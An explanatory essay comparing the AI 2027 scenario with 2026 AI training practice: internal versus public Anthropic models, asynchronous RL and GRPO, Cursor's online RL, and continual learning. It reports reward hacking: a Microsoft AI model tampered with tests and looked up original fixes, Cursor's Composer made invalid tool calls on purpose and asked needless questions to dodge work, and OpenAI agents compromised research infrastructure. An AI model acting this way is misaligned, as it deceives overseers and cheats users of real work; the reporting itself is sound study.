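In *AI 2027*, public releases don't show how good the best AI is because OpenBrain keeps its strongest agents for itself. For most of 2025 and early 2026, there was little sign of a comparable gap between companies' internal and public models. A reader who commented on AI Futures' post in early 2026 guessed that customers got the best coding agents only about a month after the companies' own staff did. The reader, who admitted to speculating, based this on Opus 4.6 coming out two months and 12 days after Opus 4.5.

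Much better evidence came on December 4, 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which gave figures for the company's models, including three it had not released. The table gives the values that 机器之心 reported from Kaplan's charts. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

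| Month (2026) | Model | Public? | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | Yes | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| August | Internal model | No | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| September | Internal model | No | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | Yes | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| November | Internal model | No | 0.225 | 186.3 |

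The internal models' lead over the public ones grew from 1.2 points in August to 4.4 in September and 6.9 in November. For comparison, Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5. The time lag also grew. Opus 5.5 overtook the August internal model within about a month, as the reader guessed, but no public Claude model had matched the September one by early December, at least two months later. The chart gives only months, and the exact lag depends on whether they mark the end of training or the start of internal use. Even so, the scenario's gap of several months between the best internal model and its public equivalent now looks realistic. Kaplan confirmed that the internal model with the lowest loss is the strongest one Anthropic uses in-house.

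OpenAI also has an unreleased model. Its pretraining loss was 0.732 in November, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots the model with a separate symbol and leaves it out of the trend line. The model has no public capability score, so its lead over GPT-6.2 Astra in practical work is unknown.

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer think these models can be released safely, and some want to reserve future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.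 In the scenario, OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 partly because of its dangerous abilities, so the scenario also got one of the motives right.

None of this establishes that the internal models come from an unbroken training run. The best available evidence is the pretraining loss of Anthropic's three models, which fell from 0.238 to 0.231 to 0.225. Kaplan explains that pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL, so all three models would have the same loss if Anthropic had taken one base model in August and kept running RL on it until November. The falling losses count against that simplest version of continuous training, because they mean something changed in pretraining each time. Anthropic may have made three separate base models, or it may have continued to pretrain one set of weights and branched off a new model every month or two. We can't tell which from the published figures.

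Older Claude models show the opposite pattern from the newer series, in which the base model keeps changing. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. These figures are consistent with several rounds of post-training on one base model but, as with OpenAI's models, similar losses don't prove that the models share a base.

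An outsider with access to the company can't necessarily say more. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent part of October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster, and a detailed account of how one internal model was developed from another would be that kind of information.

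## Training each version on the work of the last

Release dates reveal little about unbroken RL, which is how Agent-2 is trained in *AI 2027*. Developers' technical reports are more useful because they explain how an RL run works, how often it changes the weights and why it stops. Ordinary RL already trains each version of a model on the work of earlier versions, many times a day, but runs with no planned end are much harder to find.

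### The loop

RL on a language model repeats four steps:

1. Machines running the current weights attempt a batch of tasks, usually several times each.
2. A grader, which may be a program or another model, scores each attempt.
3. A separate group of machines, the learners, uses the scores to change the weights.
4. The learners send the new weights to the machines that make the attempts, and the next batch begins.

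*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case, a model with 106 billion weights from the company Prime Intellect. In each round, the model made 4,096 attempts, 16 at each of 256 problems. Programs compared its mathematical answers with known solutions and ran its code against up to 15 tests.

The third step needs a rule for turning scores into changes. A common one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which "policy" means the model considered as something that chooses the next token. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on that company's first reasoning model, gives a version of it. The model makes G attempts at a task, which receive scores R₁ to R_G. The advantage of attempt i measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

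Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

If one of four attempts succeeds and scores 1 while the others score 0, the success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four succeed, they score the same and the model learns nothing from the task.

Training then changes the weights θ to increase this objective:

J(θ) = E[ (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ min( rᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) ]

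rᵢₜ = π_θ(yᵢₜ | hᵢₜ) / π_old(yᵢₜ | hᵢₜ)

Here yᵢₜ is the token at position t of attempt i, and hᵢₜ is the task and the part of the attempt before that token. π_old is the token's probability under the old weights, which generated the attempt, and π_θ is its probability under the weights in training. The ratio r is π_θ divided by π_old. N is the total number of tokens in the attempts, and E is the average over tasks and over attempts generated with the old weights. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit.

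The ratio is there because the attempts come from weights that are already out of date. Suppose the old weights ran a certain command 10% of the time in some situation, and the new weights would run it 20% of the time. A batch of old attempts contains the command half as often as new attempts would, so each instance has to count double, and r is 2. The old probability cancels out in general:

Σ π_old(y) × [π_θ(y) / π_old(y)] × A(y) = Σ π_θ(y) × A(y)

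The left side averages over what the old weights did, and the right side averages over what the new weights would do. The correction is only approximate for a long attempt, because the new weights might never have reached the same situation. Correcting for that as well means multiplying the ratios of all the tokens, and the product can quickly become very large. If each of a thousand tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and that one attempt would outweigh the rest of the batch. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) identifies such large ratios as a source of noisy updates when attempts are old.

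Clipping limits how far one batch can push the model. With ε at 0.2, a successful attempt stops making a token more likely once its ratio reaches 1.2, and a failed attempt stops making one less likely at 0.8. Microsoft AI uses much wider limits, 0.4 and at least 2.5, and continually adjusts the upper one to keep the model's choices varied. The formula sets no limit when the weights have moved in the wrong direction, such as when a token from a failed attempt has become more likely. Microsoft AI found that this sometimes caused sudden, very large updates, so it added a second cap at a ratio of 50.

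### Attempts that outlast the weights

In the simplest kind of RL, the model's weights aren't updated until the last attempt in the batch is finished. *DORA* (2026) calls this a strict barrier between making attempts and training on them. This approach works well enough for short mathematical problems, but agents' tasks vary a lot in length, and one slow attempt can leave thousands of chips idle.

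Asynchronous RL removes the barrier. Some machines make attempts continuously, while others update the weights whenever enough attempts are finished. Prime Intellect used this approach for *INTELLECT-2* (2025) to spread the work over computers it didn't control. Those computers made the attempts, and trusted central machines computed the updates. The attempts lagged two steps behind the updates, so training didn't have to wait for data to be sent between machines. When Prime Intellect announced its next model, *INTELLECT-3*, it called asynchronous training the only practical way to scale RL to long agent tasks.

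The drawback is that attempts go stale before the learners can train on them. If an agent spends ten hours on a programming task while the learners produce new weights every twenty minutes, the weights will have changed 30 times by the time the grader scores the attempt. An attempt made by version 100 of the model would then train version 130, which might have approached the task quite differently.

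Many developers would throw this attempt away. Senghaas and colleagues discarded any attempt that spanned more than eight versions. Each training step took about 25 minutes at the longest attempt length, so the limit corresponds to roughly three hours and twenty minutes. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes a similar rule based on the oldest version that contributed to an attempt.

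Developers also change the weights during an attempt, so more than one version can contribute to it. The machine pauses, loads the new weights and continues from the token where it stopped. In the ten-hour example, version 100 would write the first token and version 130 the last, so the average token would be about 15 versions old instead of 30. Keeping every old version to calculate the ratios would be impractical, so the GLM-5 team saved each token's probability when the model produced it. Training then ignores tokens whose ratio has moved too far from 1.

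A model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, and after an update those results are out of date because they come from the old weights. *PipelineRL* (2025) explains that recalculating them is possible but slows the work. *Motif 3* (2026) reports keeping the old results.

The time savings are large. Senghaas and colleagues found that each step took more than twice as long without updates during attempts. *Relax* (2026) reports that an earlier asynchronous system, AReaL, trained models up to 2.77 times faster.

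| Model | When new weights go to the machines making attempts | Oldest attempts used |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3 | After every step, about every 25 minutes | 8 versions |
| GLM-5 (agent tasks) | After a fixed number of steps, not published | A fixed limit, not published |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | After every 5 steps | 8 deliveries, or 40 steps |
| Motif 3 | After every step | 1 step |

A limit on how old attempts can be isn't strictly necessary. The system in *Laminar* (2025) has none, and its attempts are typically less than three versions old when they finish. Harder problems tend to take longer, so *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that rejecting the stalest attempts may disproportionately reject the hardest problems. Microsoft AI also found that attempts at its hardest problems were the most out of date, and it reduced the size of its updates by 10% when it allowed longer attempts.

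This is awkward for the scenario because its agents train on long research tasks. If a task takes three days, updating the model often won't make the result arrive sooner, and by then the company will have replaced the weights that produced much of the attempt.

### Dozens of updates a day

At 25 minutes a step, INTELLECT-3's weights changed about 58 times a day. The scenario's Agent-2 gets new weights once a day, so on frequency alone, RL had passed the prediction more than a year early. In March 2027, the scenario has three datacenters producing data and two updating weights. RL runs had also split their hardware this way more than a year early. INTELLECT-3 used 44 groups of chips for attempts and 16 for training, and Microsoft AI's largest run used 4,096 chips for attempts and 768 for training.

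But INTELLECT-3's new weights went only to machines working on practice problems, while OpenBrain gives Agent-2's new weights to researchers who rely on them for their work. This would be technically simple, since a company could copy the latest checkpoint to its staff's servers every midnight. However, the staff would be using a model that had been tested very little, and RL runs can fail without much warning. Senghaas and colleagues found that the software that generates a model's attempts and the software that trains it can give the same token noticeably different probabilities, even with identical weights. If uncorrected, this mismatch could crash a run several days in.

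### How runs end

Most of the documented runs stop after days or weeks. RL took 4.7 days for the largest K2-Horizon model. INTELLECT-3 took two months on 512 chips, but that includes earlier training on demonstrations and side experiments. Even two full months of RL would have been only about 3,500 steps at 25 minutes each. Microsoft AI reports runs of thousands of steps without giving their length in days.

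Developers often plan from the start how training will end. GLM-5 went through RL for reasoning, then for agent tasks, and then for general behavior. Because each stage can damage skills learned in earlier ones, its developers finished by training the model to match each earlier stage's final checkpoint on that stage's kind of task. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models in parallel, one for science and coding, one for agent tasks, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then trained a single model on all three specialists' attempts and gave it a short final round of RL. Both methods need finished checkpoints to learn from, so they don't fit easily with a single run that never ends.

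INTELLECT-3 comes closest to being trained with no planned end. Its rewards and test scores were still rising when Prime Intellect released it, and the company said it was continuing to train the model on more agent tasks. As in the scenario, one checkpoint went into use while its successor was still in training. However, Prime Intellect changed the mix of tasks and was working toward another release, rather than replacing the deployed model daily.

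During the science and coding RL run for MAI-Thinking-1, the team replaced the model's weights and continued training. Early on, small numerical errors sometimes built up until the model's performance collapsed. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse often didn't help, because the errors had damaged the weights many steps earlier. So the team collected the model's attempts from the later part of the run, trained a copy of the pre-RL model to imitate them, and continued RL from that copy. About a million attempts were enough to match the old model's performance, and attempts from several late checkpoints worked better than those from the last one alone.

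The team used the same method to move its progress to a newly pretrained model. A company could keep improving an agent this way for years, with each version learning from the work of the last, even if none of the original weights survived. This would look like continuous training to users, but it isn't strictly unbroken RL, because each transfer starts from different weights and lets the developer remove unwanted attempts. Microsoft AI mentions filtering out attempts in which the model had cheated to get its reward.

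These reports come from companies that chose to publish their methods, and most of their models were weaker than the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. A leading company with more computing power and more reliable software could have a much longer run in progress. The reports make that technically plausible, especially since INTELLECT-3 was still improving when its developers stopped training to release it.

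### Keeping the model supplied with tasks

A training run that never ended would need a constant supply of new tasks. Once a model solves a problem every time, further attempts teach it nothing, so Senghaas and colleagues removed such problems from the pool. Microsoft AI trained only on problems that the model solved in 10% to 80% of its attempts. As a model improves, more of an existing collection becomes too easy to be useful.

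The scenario gives Agent-2 an "ever-expanding" collection of tasks, and developers have become much better at building them in bulk. Microsoft AI started with 102 million proposed code changes on the public site GitHub and narrowed them to 4.87 million linked to a description of a problem. An AI agent then tried to build a working copy of each project in which a model could attempt the repair. It succeeded for 2.08 million, and 265,617 of those passed all the later checks. The team also used some of the rejects to generate new problems. GLM-5's developers built more than 10,000 software tasks in nine programming languages, and Prime Intellect's public collection had more than 500 environments, each able to hold thousands of problems. INTELLECT-3 used only a small part of that collection.

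Developers use earlier models to choose and create training tasks, so a model can shape its successor's training even if the successor learns from none of its attempts. For GLM-5's training in mathematics and science, the developers looked for problems that the previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models from other companies could solve. An early version of their search agent had visited more than two million useful web pages, and the team turned these into a network of facts from which it generated harder questions. The team then dropped any question that an early agent could answer in a few steps.

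Developers differ in how much AI-generated material they use. Before RL, INTELLECT-3 was trained on worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, another company's model. Microsoft AI kept AI-generated text out of pretraining as far as it could and didn't train on output from other companies' models, but it relied heavily on its own models' attempts after pretraining. The scenario's January 2027 entry, which describes large amounts of synthetic data, is therefore probably right for some developers but doesn't describe others well.

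Graders also need maintenance, and in an endless run that work would never be finished. Microsoft AI caught its model looking up the original repair online, searching a project's saved history for it, and tampering with the tests. The team blocked each route, used a language model to watch for new ones, and had people review the suspicious cases.

### Agents that look after the training

Ordinary software runs the loop without a person having to start each cycle. It sends out the tasks, collects the scores and delivers the weights, and in Microsoft AI's system it also restarts broken machines and raises an alarm if training stops advancing. People, and increasingly agents, build tasks, fix bugs, watch for strange results and decide what to do about them.

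OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, describes how much of this work the company's agents had taken over. In January, its researchers used agents mostly to write code for research and infrastructure. By August, they were using agents more in every category, notably for technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of use. People still set research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

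The agents also needed help with longer jobs. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An agent left alone with a run that never ends would have to be very reliable. If it monitored the run successfully on 90% of days, and its failures were independent, it would get through a week without a failure about 48% of the time.

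The post also reports that on July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down the service that provides isolated training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. While it strengthened its security and monitoring, it paused RL on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, the equivalent of about 14 of Agent-2's daily updates.

An emergency stop doesn't show that the run had a planned end, since OpenAI could have continued from the same weights afterward. The events that followed show how easily a company can shift training from one model to another. On August 7, OpenAI placed extra restrictions on Astra, its strongest model, because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power for RL on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. Other models received 17.2% more, which made up for about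 85% of the drop and kept the company's total RL at nearly the same scale. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. In its account, published three days later, it did not make clear whether RL on the same weights continued after the release.

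## Training on live use and learning on the job

In the RL runs that developers describe in technical reports, models practice on tasks prepared for training. Cursor, the code-editor company, also trains two of its models on the work they do for users, which makes it the clearest public case of training on live use. Learning on the job is a bigger step, and no leading developer is known to sell a general-purpose agent that does it.

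### Rewards from a key press

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a huge record of which suggestions people accept.

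Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The company can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

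which is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance is worth 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance costs 0.15. The model therefore does best by making the first suggestion and leaving out the second, though nobody has trained it to estimate p directly.

The real reward is more complicated and takes the length of a suggestion into account, for good reason. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimized its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions and added other goals, such as how much of the accepted text stays in the code.

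Cursor keeps its training data current by quickly releasing each new checkpoint to users and collecting their reactions to it. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 updates a day. About 25 to 33 million requests arrive in that time.

Cursor released the resulting model on September 12, 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The improvement was mostly in when the model made suggestions, since users accepted roughly as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) while seeing far fewer that they didn't want.

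A company can improve this kind of product without a live training loop, through the ordinary practice of releasing successive versions. GitHub launched a similar model for predicting edits and improved it through several major updates.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands, so there is much more to score than a key press. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments, but Jackson and colleagues explain in their March 2026 post that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent. Training on real sessions avoids having to simulate that person.

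With the five-hour cycle, Cursor can replace Composer's weights four or five times a day. Before each release, the company runs automatic tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and deploys the new checkpoint only if it finds no significant decline.

Cursor measured the results for Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are useful but modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't report how many cycles produced them. Cursor still builds major versions in ordinary stages. For Composer 2, it continued pretraining an existing model and then ran large-scale RL, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

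Training on live use also gave Composer new ways to cheat. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. For example, if success scores 1 and failure scores −1, an agent with a 30% chance of success would average −0.4 by attempting the task, but 0 by making an invalid call. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

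Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Users sometimes need such questions, so this was harder to recognize as cheating. Nothing in the reward limited the behavior, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

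Both tricks rely on the same arithmetic as Tab, where doing nothing scores zero, which is better than a negative expected reward. This is the intended behavior for an autocomplete model, but for an agent asked to fix a bug, it's a way of avoiding the work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas a real user who wanted working code is likely to complain. Live training only helps with failures that users notice and dislike. It wouldn't have caught the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update, because users' ratings had encouraged that behavior.

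### How close Cursor comes to Agent-2

| | Cursor Tab | Composer | Agent-2 in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between checkpoints | 1.5 to 2 hours | About 5 hours | 1 day |
| Main training data in the loop | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Users' reactions to coding work | Prepared tasks and synthetic data |
| Typical work | One edit | Short coding tasks | AI research |
| Tests before each release | None described | Automatic tests | None described |

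Cursor updates its models more often than OpenBrain updates Agent-2, and it trains on more real work than the scenario's January 2027 entry describes. One of the scenario's authors later described the training more broadly, writing in a June 2025 comment that OpenBrain would add training runs every week and eventually every day, with "an increasingly high amount of on-the-job real world data". Cursor's loop fits that description well, and it was working more than a year before the scenario's daily updates begin.

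The main difference is in what the models do. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the company wants to use all of the model's capacity for one task, software engineering inside Cursor. A narrow product is easier to test, and its users supply plenty of relevant data. SemiAnalysis says such data let Cursor and its rival Windsurf post-train competitive models without the resources of a leading AI company.

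Short tasks also make the five-hour cycle possible. Users usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, so nearly all of a cycle's data can come from the checkpoint in training. On a two-day research project, the feedback would arrive about ten checkpoints late. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but clearer because users will judge a finished piece of work. The team is adapting the loop to these changes.

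### The intermediate-checkpoint claim

A general-purpose model that got new weights every day would resemble Agent-2 more closely than Cursor's models do. In July 2026, the RL researcher Will Brown said yes when asked whether a developer was deploying intermediate RL checkpoints, which are copies of a model from a training run still in progress. The model was probably Qwen3.8-Max-Preview. Alibaba presented it in Shanghai on July 19, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claims it’s second only to Claude Fable 5* (2026). An unsigned news summary, *Alibaba Qwen Praised for Releasing Daily Checkpoints of Qwen 3.8 Preview*, describes Alibaba updating the checkpoint daily and inviting users to report what breaks.

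Alibaba's launch announcement doesn't confirm this. On August 3, Alibaba (2026) credited part of the finished model's ability to more RL environments and more computing power, but didn't mention daily checkpoints. Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026), which includes a copy of the longer release notes, reports steady gains on dozens of work benchmarks as RL continued. A chart in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* shows the model's score rising from 0.474 to a peak of 0.725 over its RL training.

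With gains that steady, Alibaba could well have had a better checkpoint to release each day. But the preview could also have changed daily for other reasons, such as short rounds of separate post-training or changes to the software around the model. The claim is plausible, but Alibaba has not confirmed it.

If Brown was right, the practice lasted at most 15 days, from the preview to the official launch, and the company released fixed weights soon afterward. That would be an example of deploying a model during its RL run, but not of a run with no planned end. It wouldn't necessarily be training on live use either, because engineers can use bug reports to fix the training tasks without training on users' sessions.

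### Obstacles to learning on the job

Training on new material can damage old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that predict when machines at the manufacturer Bosch need maintenance. Over five years, the models had to cover 25 product configurations, and the old ones remained in production as new ones arrived. The machines produced too much data for Bosch to keep it all and retrain from scratch. Methods designed to protect earlier knowledge reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included ordinary further training. These weren't language models, and the task was narrow, so the result is better evidence of how expensive forgetting can be than that anyone has solved it.

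Language models have the same problem in a less predictable form. RL on mathematics reliably improves mathematics but makes the model worse at other things. Daily AI Digest (2026) summarizes a paper that studied this in a model with 4 billion weights. The researchers found that training one skill could damage another even when the two kinds of training pushed the weights in almost unrelated directions across the whole model, rather than opposite ones. A short refresher in the damaged skill could restore it without harming the rest, so training may disrupt a skill without fully erasing it. That's encouraging for a company that retests its model regularly, but an agent learning alone would first have to notice what it had lost.

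Feedback from real work is also scarce. Cursor needs billions of tokens for one update because users' reactions are noisy. One employee might correct an agent only a few times a day. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment with 22 bug reports, RL helped much less than keeping records of earlier attempts in the model's input.

Separate weights for each user would be expensive as well. The largest K2-Horizon model fills 758 gigabytes, so a company with a thousand employees would need 758 terabytes to store a full copy for each of them. Shared models are cheap to run partly because the same chips can process many users' requests together, which would be harder with separate copies. Training only a small set of added weights for each user would cost less. If the additions were 1% of the model's size, a thousand sets would take up about 7.6 terabytes, though they might hold less of what each person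 taught the agent. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or types of work, which would require far fewer copies than one per user.

Each copy would then need its own testing. Cursor tests one new checkpoint every five hours and gives everyone the same model. If a thousand agents changed their own weights overnight, the company would have to test a thousand models by morning, and finding a problem in one would not help it much in checking the others. A developer could test only a few important behaviors, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that a standard set of tests can miss important behavior.

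### Patel's argument and the replies

Dwarkesh Patel thinks these problems will hold AI back for years. In a June 2025 essay, he described spending more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). The tools were meant to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated their work five out of ten. The human editors had become very good by noticing small things about the audience and adjusting, but the models started each session with the same abilities.

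Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next. No student could play well just from reading the instructions, however good they became. Patel predicted that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Patel also estimated that the chance of an AI learning a white-collar job as easily as a human would not reach 50% until 2032.

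The *AI 2027* author who commented on the essay agreed with much of it but gave a 50% chance of such learning by the end of 2028. The author expected AI to automate coding first and then speed up the research needed to solve the problem. *AI 2027* describes a crude solution in early 2027, with frequent additional training runs, and a better one later that year. Patel's 2032 date and the author's 2028 date therefore depend largely on how much AI will speed up AI research.

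Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether human learning is so different from RL. People often notice, on their own or after a colleague's comment, that something went well or badly, and adjust. Greenblatt argued that AI could do the same, but is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each example. These are differences of degree, and AI was improving on both. Greenblatt also thought simple further training could probably handle Patel's podcast tasks, and that AI agents often failed at software engineering for other reasons, such as confusion.

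Greenblatt also estimated how powerful human-like learning would be. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while developers would soon train models with 10²⁷ operations, or more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. AI that learned as much as a person from the same experience and computing would almost immediately become vastly superhuman. Greenblatt therefore expected AI to automate AI research before it matched the best human learners.

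Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* noted that developers were paying for huge numbers of practice environments to teach models to use browsers and spreadsheets. It argued that this was a waste of money if models would soon learn such things on the job, and that human-level AI was not close if they wouldn't. Patel accepted that it makes sense to teach everyone's model to use a browser once, but said that most jobs also depend on local knowledge. At a dinner, a biologist had described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, and an AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares slides differently, and nobody wants to build a training program for every such task.

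A commenter defending *AI 2027* replied that a large group of agents could build those programs itself. The agents might notice that they lacked a skill, create practice tasks and train their successors. If they needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person but had 10,000 copies at work, they would collect enough about ten times faster than one person. The commenter admitted that this wouldn't work for everything, since nobody can send 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 different wars.

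Developments in 2026 support parts of both positions. Microsoft AI and others kept building huge numbers of practice tasks, as Patel would expect from companies that hadn't solved learning on the job. But OpenAI's agents took over a growing share of its research work without any announced ability to learn this way, so the ability now seems less necessary for automating AI research. Patel's claim was mainly about ordinary office work, where local knowledge may matter more.

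### Longer memories and better notes

The same commenter suggested that in-context learning might become good enough to replace changes to the weights. An agent would enter an unfamiliar workplace, work things out as it went and write notes to itself. Patel had already objected that summaries lose too much. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes reversed an improvement that it and Patel had worked hard on, because its summary of the session omitted the reason for the change.

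Cursor has since addressed this weakness with RL. Aigazine reports that the company trains its model to summarize its own work when its context window fills up, using about a fifth of the tokens the full record would take. If the agent leaves out a reason it needs later, it's more likely to fail the task and lose the reward, so training should favor summaries that keep such reasons. The agent still forgets anything that wasn't useful in its practice tasks, which could easily include one editor's taste in video clips.

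Qwen3.8-Max shows how far a model can improve at a task without a reported change to its weights. Tabbit describes a chip-design problem in which the model had to build a working circuit from as few logic gates as possible. Its first correct design used 8,298 gates. Over about 500 interactions, it tested and rewrote the design until it used 678. In an online competition, it raised its accuracy from 0.60 to 0.853 over 45 entries within 24 hours. Both tasks gave it quick, clear scores, which Patel's editors rarely got.

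The model also spent about 16 days building a software framework for agents and improving it in response to users' requests and test results. The project accumulated 265 saved changes. A later copy of Qwen could use that framework, so the improvements outlast the session even if the weights stay the same. Alibaba calls the framework "self-evolving", which readers could easily take to mean that the model is continually trained.

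### Forecasts for 2026

Some people expected much faster progress on learning that changes the weights. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, includes one from a user called Testingthewaters, who expected a new line of research to produce a small language model at about GPT-4's level within six months. The model would constantly update its weights as it read, so it could take in practically unlimited text. The review graded the forecast false. Models at GPT-4's level were no longer remarkable by then, so the constant learning was probably the harder part.

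Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the most confident forecast for 2026. He said on the *No Priors* podcast that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" that year, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction*. The same article reports that researchers at Google DeepMind also expected 2026 to be the turning point, and that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, thought the problem would be easier than it looked. Ilya Sutskever was more cautious and expected AI to take five to twenty years to learn as well as a human.

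By early December 2026, the public record didn't support Douglas's forecast if "solved" means that an agent learns a job the way a new employee does. Cursor trained a shared model on thousands of people's work, and Anthropic and OpenAI sold agents that kept files of notes and skills. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that in June the machine-vision company MVTec announced a continual-learning feature for adapting image recognition to changing factory conditions. This product does learn after installation, but in a very narrow field.

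Research had moved further, with systems such as CLaaS and Fan and colleagues' self-editing model, but both were experiments. Researchers were still working on the problem of forgetting, in which models lose old knowledge as they learn. In September, 雷峰网's *持续学习*, a Chinese news page on continual learning, listed new work on how to prevent it.

Patel had made a weaker prediction for 2026. He thought AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning, and that it would be progress, but that human-level learning would take another five to ten years. He looks right about the progress, although the leading companies' closest products store what they learn outside the weights. Patel also expected competition to bring crude early versions to the public quickly, giving outsiders plenty of warning. That is less certain now that Anthropic has kept stronger models in-house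 for months, because it could also be using an early version of learning on the job internally.

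## New pretraining runs and decisions to wait

Cursor's training loops and the RL runs in developers' technical reports all improve an existing model. *AI 2027* predicts that this kind of training will eventually replace new pretraining. In June 2027, OpenBrain decides against new giant training runs and puts its computing power into near-continuous RL. No accident or safety decision stops its training before Agent-4 alarms the safety team. By early December 2026, real companies were getting more out of new pretraining than they had in years, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had deliberately held back some of their training.

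### Smaller runs than the scenario expected

In *AI 2027*, Agent-0 takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, and Agent-1, which OpenBrain finishes in late 2025, takes 4 × 10²⁷. When AI Futures graded the scenario's 2025 predictions in February 2026, it judged that no company had yet carried out a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which was a year old by then, so the jump in size that the scenario predicted for late 2025 hadn't happened.

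Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect and a cofounder, wrote in December 2026 that people often overestimate how much compute its models need. According to 机器之心, he said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and that many took far less. That is less than a tenth of the figure for Agent-0 and less than a fortieth of the figure for Agent-1.

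The figure is for a single training run, and it isn't clear whether McCandlish counted RL or only pretraining. It probably leaves out failed runs, small experiments and the computing used to generate synthetic data. It also covers only "most" of the released models, so the largest one could be over the limit, and it doesn't cover the three unreleased models in Kaplan's charts. But these omissions would have to be very large to bring the total up to Agent-1's. If McCandlish counted only pretraining, and RL used as much computing again, the total would be under 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a twentieth of Agent-1's. RL would have to use at least 39 times as much computing as pretraining to reach Agent-1's total.

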